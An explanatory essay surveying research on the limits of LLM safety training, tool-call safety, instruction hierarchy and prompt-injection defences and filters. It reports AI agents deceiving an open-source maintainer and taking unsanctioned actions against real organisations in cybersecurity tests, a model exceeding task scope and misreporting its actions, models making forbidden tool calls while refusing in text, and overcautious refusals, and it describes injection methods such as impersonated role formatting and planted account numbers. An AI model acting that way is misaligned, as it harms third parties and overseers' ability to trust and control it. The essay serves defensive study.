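*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi, Panda and colleagues, examined the Gemma and Llama 2 models and found that safety training often mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Once a model has begun an unsafe response, the rest may be almost as probable as before training. The KL objective applies to whole outputs, and making the opening words of a harmful response unlikely is enough to make the whole response unlikely.

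A later training method affects tokens further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a method that presents training examples in a planned order with direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Across three models, the new method suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses about three times as much in total as direct preference optimisation did. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The models were also better at resisting attacks that bypass the opening tokens.

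A model may also contain information about harm that it doesn't use. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a signal of harmfulness in models' internal activations that became clearer as a harmful response went on. Researchers could read it best by inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

These results suggest that shallow training is a fault of particular methods, not an unavoidable property of RLHF. Fixing it will lower the failure rate. Deeper training makes suppression stronger but still finite, so the formula for the optimum continues to apply.

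### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if training leaves an undesired behaviour with any probability above zero, some prompt can trigger it.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

The model is a mixture of an ill-behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved component, P₊. Before anyone enters a prompt, P₋ has weight α, which safety training makes small. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and the average score under P₋ is negative.

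A prompt s changes the weights by Bayes' rule. The odds of the ill-behaved component become:

(α / (1 − α)) · (P₋(s) / P₊(s))

Wolf and colleagues assume that the components remain distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence of text from the ill-behaved component adds, on average, at least a fixed amount, d, to the logarithm of that likelihood ratio. A long enough prompt can then make up for any α above zero, however small.

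The conference slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* give the upper limit on the share of good responses after a prompt of n sentences:

1 / (1 + exp(d·n − log(1/α)))

If α is one in a million and d is 1, the limit falls below 50% at 14 sentences and drops to about 0.2% at 20. If α were a thousand times smaller, reaching the same limit would take only about seven more sentences, because the required length grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

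The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The model behaves like a fixed mixture with a clearly ill-behaved part, and that part stays distinguishable however long the prompt becomes.
- The weight of the ill-behaved part is above zero.
- The model's weights stay fixed during use, and nothing else intervenes in its internal values.
- The attacker can enter a prompt of the required length.

The mixture assumption is the most debatable. Any distribution can be split mathematically into two parts, but the theorem needs parts that respond to prompts in a particular way. A model might instead treat a long run of hostile text as evidence of an attack and become more cautious. Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Meta's LLaMA models, where the prompts they constructed caused the predicted misbehaviour, but those models are now several generations old. According to the slides, altering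 a model's internal values during use might remedy the weakness.

The assumption about the attacker may also not hold in an office. Someone who can send one short invoice controls far less of the context than a user who can hold a long conversation, and software can limit how much of the invoice the model reads.

### How high the remaining rate is

Neither the formula nor the theorem implies a high failure rate in ordinary use. If each request had a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a harmful call, an agent service handling a billion requests a day would expect about one harmful call every three years. RLHF allows rates that low. In the worked example, a reward gap of 23β would reduce the probability of the harmful call from 1% to about one in a trillion.

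Dutt and colleagues call training support-preserving if every output that was possible before training remains possible afterward. They add that a filter that can query such a model only a limited number of times can't guarantee that no harmful output gets through. This result applies to filters that must select one of the model's outputs, since a filter free to block everything could let no harmful output through.

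Dutt and colleagues tested the idea with adversarial prompts and filters that could query a model up to 64 times. For a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, one filter cut harmful outputs from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. But keyword rules decided which outputs counted as harmful, so some of the remaining 9% could be mislabelled. A rate above zero at 64 queries also doesn't prove that the rate would stay above zero at 64,000. The researchers say they are not claiming that alignment is impossible or that existing systems are inevitably unsafe.

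Even a very low failure rate in conversation may not carry over to an agent's tool calls.

### From words to tool calls

A reward model trained mostly on written answers has little information about tool calls. In the worked example, suppose the reward gap is 5β for explaining how to make a fraudulent payment but only 1β for making it. A starting probability of 1% then falls to 0.007% for the explanation but only to 0.4% for the payment. The tool descriptions in an agent's context can also raise the starting probability of a call.

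*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models available in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models received simulated tools in fields such as finance and medicine, then requests for forbidden actions, usually with a jailbreak. Under a neutral system message, Claude attempted no forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Much of Claude's lead arose because it made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs. Among runs in which the models used tools, 11% to 24% had no forbidden calls.

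A reminder to check authorisation raised every model's rate of safe runs, Claude's to 95% and GPT-5.2's from 31% to 73%. Even so, in 219 runs, about 5% of the total, the six models refused the request in their final text although they had attempted a forbidden call. When the system message encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted such a call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in writing.

Some of these refusals may have been partly effective. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, so a model that refused could have already looked up private records and then declined to reveal them. In most of the fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden. A late refusal may still protect a medical record, but it can't undo a payment the office assistant has already made.

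In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues made a more direct comparison in October 2026. They wrote matched versions of each request, one for a chat without tools and others for an agent with tools, and tested five open models. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests in chat, and how often it then made an unsafe tool call for one of those requests.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Same, with safety reminders |
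|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals failed to carry over to tool use more than twice as often, a difference that a chat score would not have revealed. Command R's figure is low partly because it rarely used tools. It made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

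Unlike the chat prompts, the prompts for agents also named specific tools, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording. These open models are also smaller and older than the leading commercial ones, so their rates don't predict what a current flagship model would do.

Gupta and colleagues then compared the models' internal activations for harmful and benign requests and calculated a direction that separates the two. Earlier research had linked this direction to refusal. The signal along it was weaker with tools in four of the five models, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. When one unsafe and one safe case were picked at random, the unsafe case had the weaker signal between 76% and 86% of the time.

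Restoring the signal to its level in chat eliminated between 13% and 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models stopped calling a tool. At least 80% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than which action it chooses. This interpretation is uncertain for Qwen and Gemma, because removing the direction made them refuse more often in chat.

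Refusal training can carry over to tool calls in some models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several small models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 benign requests with normal responses. Three combinations of model and training recipe made fewer harmful tool calls while still handling the benign requests tested. In other combinations, two models stopped calling tools even for benign requests, and another produced repeated tool-call tokens. Each result came from a single training run, so the pattern across models may not be stable.

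### Training on rules, reasoning and actions

Developers now use models as well as people to compare answers. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model judges outputs against written principles, and those judgments replace many of the human comparisons. This lowers the cost of covering more situations, such as payments to a recipient whose account details have changed, and the developer can read and revise the principles. However, the principles affect the reward rather than controlling the model directly, and the model still learns from a finite set of examples.

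Another approach trains a model to reason about a safety policy before it answers. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work by Guan and colleagues showing that this can improve refusals. A model that works through a rule about changed bank details is more likely to apply it to an invoice it has never seen. But the reasoning is also a sequence of probable tokens, and the action that follows can contradict it. In 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs, a keyword classifier found reasoning that acknowledged the risk before the model acted. Cartagena and Teixeira describe that classification as exploratory.

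Reinforcement learning in agent environments addresses the gap between words and actions more directly. Developers put the model in a simulated office, let it call tools, and reward it according to what happens. A payment to the wrong account can lower the reward even if the accompanying message is perfect. Developers can also include conflicting instructions in this training.

A training environment can reward only what its designers check. If a simulated office gives full reward whenever every invoice is paid, it also rewards an agent that pays them by using an administrator's password without permission. A check for unauthorised access would fix that case, but the designers have to think of it. Persistence is useful in an agent, but it becomes a problem when the only remaining way to finish the task is unauthorised.

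### Overreach in the AISI test

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed overreach of this kind outside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to prevent misuse.

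In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent deceived a maintainer while trying to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

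Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI concludes that they took these actions to complete the challenge. Nobody had specifically told them to avoid social engineering either, and AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Because the classifiers were off, the test comes closer to measuring what training alone prevents than a test of a finished product would.

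The counts imply that about 21% of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs contained an unsanctioned action. These are poor estimates of a general failure rate. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and later agents reused material an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a setup mistake also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within its limits. AISI points out that this doesn't fully explain the actions, because agents with the correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way.

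AISI also calls its evidence mixed on whether the agents' reasoning treated the targets as real. Anthropic had reported a similar problem a week earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic's review of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations after a configuration error connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet.

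The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognized that they were real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion in its reasoning, then reversed it and carried on as if in a simulation. The newest, an internal research prototype, stopped on its own, though Anthropic said it had still gone too far. Newer training may explain the difference, but three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

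### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A newer model can also be worse at staying within its authority. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do more complex work in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without checking back. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done.

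Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model did improve on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance getting through obstacles against staying within the permitted scope. This is the same conflict between helpfulness and caution, but in an agent's actions. Jain's account is consistent with training that rewarded persistence too much, but OpenAI has not identified the cause and plans to investigate it.

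The press accounts give no failure rates for these tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the model exceeded its authority once in ten tasks or once in ten thousand. But they show that a leading developer with access to all the newer training methods found a regression serious enough to cancel a launch. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new release date.

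## The instruction hierarchy as a learned ranking

Whether an agent has exceeded its authority often depends on who asked for the action. For example, paying an invoice into a new bank account is fine if the clerk asked for it, but theft if a stranger did. Developers therefore also train models on the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority from system messages down to tool output. Models learn this order only approximately, even though it is easy to define exactly.

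### The feasible-set rule

Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy in terms of sets. Let B₀ be the set of every response the model could give, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that fit the instructions of role i. The rule goes through the roles from system down to tool and updates the set at each step:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets have any response in common

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if they have none

The symbol ∩ stands for the responses that belong to both sets. A lower-ranked role can remove responses from the set left by the roles above it, but it can't restore any that those roles excluded. A response follows the hierarchy if it is still in the set after the last step.

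OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor. The developer tells the tutor to help without giving away answers, and a student asks for only the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. No response can satisfy both, so the tutor should follow the developer's instruction and ignore the student's demand. If the tutor applied this rule to the student's whole message, it would also ignore the request for help with the equation. In practice, it has to apply the rule to each instruction separately, and it should offer a first step, such as factorising.

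For the office assistant, suppose the developer's message requires it to check any change of bank details with the user before paying. The rule then works like this:

1. The system message rules out responses that assist a crime.
2. The developer's message rules out paying into a changed account that the clerk hasn't confirmed.
3. The clerk's request rules out responses that ignore this month's invoices.
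4. The stranger's line in the invoice accepts only an immediate payment to the new account. No such response is left, so the rule ignores the line.

Without the developer's sentence about bank details, the feasible-set rule alone would allow the theft if the assistant had no way of knowing that the new account belongs to a criminal. Paying into that account is one way of paying this month's invoices, so the sets in the last step overlap and the formula keeps the stranger's instruction.

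OpenAI's separate default, that instructions in tool output have no authority, should stop it. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, build a similar protection into their definition of a conflict. Under that definition, an instruction also conflicts with a higher-ranked one if it goes beyond the scope that the higher-ranked source authorised. This closes the gap in principle, but the model now has to judge scope. Here the clerk authorised payments to suppliers, so the model must work out whether the new account belongs to one.

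### From Wallace and colleagues to IH-Challenge

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the hierarchy in 2024 with three levels: system, user and tool. OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user. Wallace and colleagues trained a model on two kinds of artificial example. The model learned to follow both the lower-ranked and higher-ranked instructions when they were compatible, and to respond as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction when they conflicted.

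GPT-4o mini, an early product with this training, came out in July 2024. The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon found that the hierarchy had little effect on common kinds of prompt injection. Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* reports Rehberger's conclusion that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

Reinforcement learning seems a natural way to improve on this, since a developer can generate conflicts between instructions and reward the model for resolving them correctly. OpenAI describes several ways this can go wrong. A model may break a higher-ranked instruction because the instruction was hard to carry out, so the developer can't infer from the failure whether the model learned the ranking. If a second model grades the answers, it makes some mistakes. The model in training may also learn to score well by refusing everything.

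Guo and colleagues designed their training set, IH-Challenge, around these problems. Training on one of its conflict tasks has three stages:

1. A language model writes an easy higher-ranked instruction, such as to answer in a fixed data format or never to reveal a PIN. It also writes a short Python program that checks whether a response obeys the instruction. The researchers run each program on sample answers that should pass or fail, discard faulty programs and review the rest by hand.
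2. An attacker model without safety training writes the lower-ranked message. It proposes a message, sees whether the current version of the trained model breaks the instruction, and revises its proposal within a fixed budget of tries.
3. The model in training answers the finished conversation several times. The program grades each answer, and training makes the passing answers more probable.

The program checks only whether the model followed the higher-ranked instruction, so its result stays valid whatever the attacker writes. The attacker model's weights never change, but its messages get harder to resist because its feedback comes from a model that keeps improving. Other tasks contain harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. For example, the higher-ranked message may give a password and say that it isn't confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to reveal the password.

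A program can grade only tasks with a clear-cut answer, so Guo and colleagues left out jailbreaks and other conflicts that take judgment. None of the training tasks resembles deciding whether a supplier has really changed banks, so any protection the office assistant gets has to generalise from exercises about PINs and data formats.

### How far the training generalised

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on IH-Challenge and compared the result with the original model. The table shows the share of cases in which each version followed the higher-ranked instruction or resisted the injection.

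| Test | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, an academic benchmark | 88% | 91% |

On average, failures fell from 15.9% of cases to 5.9%. The training also improved judgments that no program had graded. With a written safety policy in the system message, the trained model gave unsafe responses in 0.7% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the original model.

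The gains on prompt injection are much less even. Failures fell from 56% to zero on the internal test, but only from 12% to 9% on CyberSecEval 2. The internal test is static and consists of attacks like one that OpenAI had already demonstrated on its Atlas browser, so a perfect score is good evidence about that family of attacks but weak evidence about others. CyberSecEval 2 also covers more than injections through tools, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Performance on conflicts between system and developer messages didn't improve.

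Guo and colleagues ran a harder check with human testers. They recruited 127 remote workers, let them refine their attacks, and offered a bounty for each combination of model and task type, to be shared among those who broke it. The testers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, or less with an output monitor added. They averaged 52 attempts per assignment against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original, so the success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

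### The cost of refusing too much

Guo and colleagues repeated the training with some groups of tasks left out to find out what each group contributed. Higher scores are better in every column of this table, so a high over-refusal score means few wrongful refusals.

| Tasks used in training | Robustness | Over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
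| Without the over-refusal tasks | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| Without the over-refusal and single-instruction tasks | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Dropping the over-refusal tasks made the model more robust and safer but much less helpful, so a developer who looked only at the robustness score would have chosen the worse product.

Also leaving out the single-instruction tasks restored most of the helpfulness. Judging by the table, I think the model learns to refuse mainly from the easiest tasks, where a refusal is often enough to pass, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

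Part of the residual failure rate therefore results from a choice. OpenAI's researchers could have chosen a model that failed 4.3% of these tests but preferred one that failed 5.9% because it answered far more legitimate requests. Even the preferred model got worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

### Where the failures concentrate

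*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested a wider range of 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, five times each. In some conflicts a user challenged the system message, and in the others a tool result contained an instruction that the user hadn't authorised. On average, the models upheld the system message against the user 84.6% of the time, but upheld the user's task against the tool result only 69.6% of the time. They passed at least 96% of comparable tasks without a conflict, so inability to do the tasks explains little of the gap.

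The result for tool conflicts depended strongly on what the injected instruction asked for:

| What the injected instruction tried to change | Average share resisted |
|---|---|
| The language, wording or format of the answer | 49.8% |
| The user's task, or the steps needed to finish it | 66.6% |
| The accuracy or completeness of the answer | 66.7% |
| The details of a tool call, such as its target | 76.7% |
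| Which actions the agent took | 77.7% |
| What information the agent disclosed | 80.3% |

If the models had ranked instructions purely by source, the content of the request would not have mattered and the rows would be much closer together. Most likely, general safety training makes models resist some injections because the action looks harmful. McCauley and colleagues chose mostly requests that are harmless in themselves to isolate the ranking, but they acknowledge that they couldn't rule out an effect from safety training. If so, the office assistant is less protected against an injected request to pay an invoice, because paying an invoice looks like ordinary work.

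Models varied widely around these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 100% of tool conflicts of every kind, while Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4% of tool conflicts. If Opus 4.6 passed all 1,824 tool scenarios, the rule of three would put its failure rate on such scenarios below about 0.2%. But McCauley and colleagues generated the scenarios from just 28 families of templates, so the scenarios are far from independent, and no attacker adapted them to the model. Opus 4.6 upheld the system message only 93% of the time when it conflicted with a user's instructions.

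In the system–user tests, models were worst at obeying a ban on calling any tools, which they followed in 53.2% of cases overall. Software can enforce that ban perfectly by not giving the model any tools.

McCauley and colleagues also varied how firmly the system message warned against trusting tool output. A detailed warning raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6% to 35.2%. A company can't assume a warning that works on one model will work on another.

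### Roles and conflicts that the model has to infer

The feasible-set rule would never fail if software could run it, but software would need a way to determine which responses satisfy each instruction. The model has to infer this from the text, and it identifies each message's role from markers in the same token sequence as everything else.

An application can remove genuine role markers from an incoming email, but not every passage that reads like a message from someone with more authority. McCauley and colleagues found that average resistance to injected instructions fell from 75.4% to 69.6% when formatting suggested that the instruction stood outside the tool result. Research by Ye and colleagues, cited in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this happens because injected text can look,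 inside the model, like text from the role it imitates.

Even when the roles are clear, the text of a passage doesn't show whether to treat it as an instruction. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an assistant whose system message forbids sharing project details outside the company. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the question is only content to report, but if the user wants the assistant to reply to them, it becomes a request that conflicts with the system message. The email is identical in both cases, so scanning its text can't determine whether it is content to report or a request to act on.

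Kariyappa and Suh divide the model's work into identifying the relevant instructions, resolving the conflict between them, and producing a response that follows the decision. To find out which step fails, they took conflicts with known answers and inserted up to eight harmless exchanges between the two conflicting messages. They then had a language model examine the tested model's written reasoning. That reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer, and they treat it only as evidence.

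Failures generally became more common as the messages moved further apart, but different models failed at different steps. In tests of simple rules, such as a word limit, Qwen3.6-35B mostly resolved the conflict wrongly when the messages were close together, and increasingly overlooked the system's instruction as the text between them grew. In tests of protected information, it mostly found the right instructions but ranked them wrongly.

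In a separate test, a system message told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model obeyed the system message 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Yet when asked directly whether the messages conflicted, it was almost always right. An agent that has worked through thirty invoices could fail in the same way, because a lot of text separates the developer's rules from its next payment.

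Some attacks contain no instruction for the hierarchy to rank. *MetaPI* (2026), which describes a way to turn ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, points out that an agent can recognise text as external and still act on a malicious value in it. For example, the stranger could leave out the sentence about new bank details and print a different account number at the bottom of the invoice.

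### Stating the rule and breaking it

A model can also rank instructions correctly and then act against that ranking. Dong and colleagues looked for this gap in eight open models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. Given one injected case and one clean case, the best probes could tell which was which 93% to 98% of the time, before the model had begun its reply. The information was already present in two models that had not been trained to behave as assistants.

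A model can contain the information that an injection is present and still fail to defend against it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly detected an injection in the small model Qwen3-8B, and used another model to classify its reasoning and next action. In 196 turns, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. In 298 turns, or 47%, the reasoning identified the risk but the model failed to defend against it. Only the remaining 140 turns combined a clear defensive judgment with a safe action.

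As a defence, they then added software that inserted a short passage at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe detected an injection. The passage told the model to ignore tasks from tool content. On difficult AgentDojo cases, the success rate of static attacks on Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 2.9%.

To study the remaining failures, Dong and colleagues ran the defence on the two hardest settings at five levels of probe sensitivity. Of 4,260 runs, 108 still ended in a successful attack after the software inserted the passage. Repeatedly in these runs, the model's reasoning contained the correct rule, but its next tool call broke it. In one run, the model worked out the restaurant recommendation the user wanted, then sent an email the injected instructions called for.

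The inserted passage states the rule, so the rule's appearance in the reasoning is weaker evidence than it might seem. But in another of the failures, the model then paraphrased the rule, which is stronger evidence.

Qwen3-8B is also much weaker than a current commercial model. Static attacks succeeded in only 0.4% of injected runs on the far larger GLM-5.2, even without any added defence. But the gap between reasoning and action isn't confined to small models. Kariyappa and Suh found that it was the main cause of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures in their tests of protected information. In one of their examples, a model's reasoning included the rule that a secret code must not appear in the answer, but its answer contained the code.

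### Instructions in tool output that the agent needs

Some instructions in tool output are part of the agent's job, so the simplest way to make a model safer, training it to ignore all of them, would also stop it from completing some legitimate tasks. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that a user asks to change a password. The website asks for a verification code, which the agent can retrieve with its own tools. The original model fetched the code and finished the task. A version trained against prompt injection stopped and asked the user for the code, even though its instructions were to complete the task alone.

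Dhouib and colleagues attribute this to lopsided training, in which the model gets much more practice at rejecting injected directions in tool output than at following legitimate ones. A developer may even want a tool to overrule the user. McCauley and colleagues mention a permission checker whose decisions the system message tells the agent to obey. The checker has authority because the system message delegated it, so the agent has to distinguish the checker's decisions from documents merely presented as containing them, which have no authority.

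The method in *RAISED* is meant to preserve this ability. A frozen copy of the model generates and solves tool-using tasks, many of which require following guidance in a tool result. It then writes injections for the tool results. A second copy trains on the same tasks, sometimes with the injections added, and learns to match the probabilities the frozen copy assigned to each token when no injection was present. The training penalty is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, the same measure used in RLHF to keep a model near its starting point. This trains the second copy to ignore injections while still using the rest of the tool result.

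The table compares the results for Gemma 4 12B with those of SecAlign++, which trains the model to prefer responses to the user's task over responses to the injection. AgentDyn is a benchmark whose tool results can contain legitimate instructions as well as injected ones. All the attacks were static.

| Version of the model | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attack success |
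|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| *RAISED* | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

SecAlign++ lost about a quarter of the original model's completed tasks on AgentDyn, where following tool output matters most, while *RAISED* lost almost none. The tradeoff between security and usefulness therefore depends partly on the training method. It is unknown how well *RAISED* holds up against an attacker who adapts. MetaSecAlign, which was trained with SecAlign++, also did well on static attacks but did worse when Nasr and colleagues searched for new ones.

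### The comparison with SQL injection

The database attack that programmers learned to prevent is called SQL injection, after the language most databases use. If a program builds its command by pasting in whatever supplier name the user typed, a user can change the command by typing a piece of SQL instead. The separate slot for user input prevents this because the database engine works out the structure of the command before filling the slot.

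The NCSC argued against applying this comparison to language models in December 2025. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the agency was concerned that people who think the two attacks are alike will put their systems at risk, because prompt injection may be much worse and harder to counter.

The NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" because they process commands and data in the same way. It advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and therefore to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit its actions instead of relying on keeping hostile text out.

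The conclusion holds no matter how often models are confused, because even a model that obeys one injection in 10,000 has no mechanism that prevents it from obeying the next one. But the claim that a model treats all text alike describes current designs, which some researchers have tried to change.

### Separating instructions from data inside the model

Zverev and colleagues defined and measured the separation between instructions and data. They placed the same short task once among a model's instructions and once in the data it was supposed to process. A model with perfect separation carries out the task only when it appears among the instructions. The models they tested fell well short of that.

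Some methods mark the boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data more clearly and train the model to respect it. *NOMOS* (2026) describes how StruQ puts the two in separate fields with reserved tokens, and how SecAlign pursues the same goal with preference training. SecAlign was the first method to bring the success rate of unseen injections below 10%. The separation still consists of markers in the sequence and the model's learned response to them.

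Other methods change how the model represents every token. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Normally the word "pay" has the same embedding in the clerk's message as in the stranger's invoice. Writing e for that embedding, the proposals work as follows:

- Segment embeddings, from Wu and colleagues (2024), add a learned list of numbers for the role, so the word becomes e + s_user in the clerk's message and e + s_tool in the invoice.
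- ASIDE, a later method from Zverev and colleagues, leaves e unchanged in instructions and applies a fixed rotation, R, to data, so the word becomes R·e in the invoice.

The application sets each token's role according to its source. An attacker can make text in a tool's output sound like a system message, but every token still carries the signal for tool output. This improves on role markers, which appear only at the edges of a message and can lose their effect on the model in a long context.

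The embedding is only the input to the first layer. Later layers combine information from all the tokens, and learned weights determine how much the role signal affects the next tool call. Unlike the database placeholder, the embedding doesn't set the influence of the invoice's instructions to zero. Dong and colleagues' results also suggest that a missing signal is often not the problem, since their models' activations already revealed the injection in cases where the model went on to obey it.

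A developer also could not cut off the invoice's influence completely, because the assistant has to read it to do the job. In a database, a supplier's name affects which records come back but not which command runs. An agent chooses its next command partly from what it has just read, as with the verification code. To give an agent the same guarantee as a database, the developer would have to fix the sequence of tool calls before the model sees any untrusted text, and have ordinary software enforce it. The NCSC cites a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues as one of the first major attempts to prevent prompt injection by design.

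Separation inside the model can therefore make impersonation much harder and lower the failure rate, and better training may make the model act on the signal more reliably. But, as *NOMOS* observes of the trained defences, the tool still runs whatever the model decides to call. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would let a false account number through, because the number would be correctly labelled as data.

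## Prompt filters as classifiers

A prompt filter might catch the false account number that gets past the agent's instruction hierarchy. The filter and the agent are trained on different examples, so an invoice that gets past one may not get past the other. But every filter misses some attacks and blocks some legitimate inputs, and with a given set of scores an operator can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

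### Examples, scores and thresholds

To build a filter, a developer needs labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, a model that learns from them to score new text, and a threshold above which software acts on the score. Many prompt injection filters are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks.

Examples of rare harms are hard to collect, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, generated them. Their filters protect Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks that seek help with weapons. The procedure resembles constitutional AI, but the written rules train a filter instead of the model itself:

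1. The researchers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the case of chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, so every text comes with a label.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invents new attacks.
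4. The researchers train the filters on all of this, plus a large pool of harmless text.

The input filter scores the whole prompt. The output filter produces a new score after every token, estimating whether the full reply will be harmful, so software can stop the reply partway through. Stopping a reply can't be undone, so the later part of training uses the highest score so far instead of the latest one.

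Developers have to choose the score at which a filter blocks text, because no particular score marks the point where text becomes dangerous. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on wrongful refusals, then tried many pairs of thresholds for their two filters and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit let the filters add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on a sample of real multi-message conversations. The limits on refusals therefore determined how many attacks the filters would catch.

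### The two error rates

The true positive rate is the share of malicious texts that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either. Both are 100% when the threshold is at the bottom of the scale, because the filter flags everything, and zero when the threshold is above the highest possible score.

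A filter therefore gets better at telling the two kinds of text apart only when its scores improve, not when its threshold moves. Better scores can come from more training data, a larger model or more information about each text. Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters and more training data both raised the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate.

### A hundred attacks in a million emails

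Suppose the office assistant's inbox receives a million emails, 100 of them malicious, and the filter has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 99 attacks and misses one. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless emails, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real.

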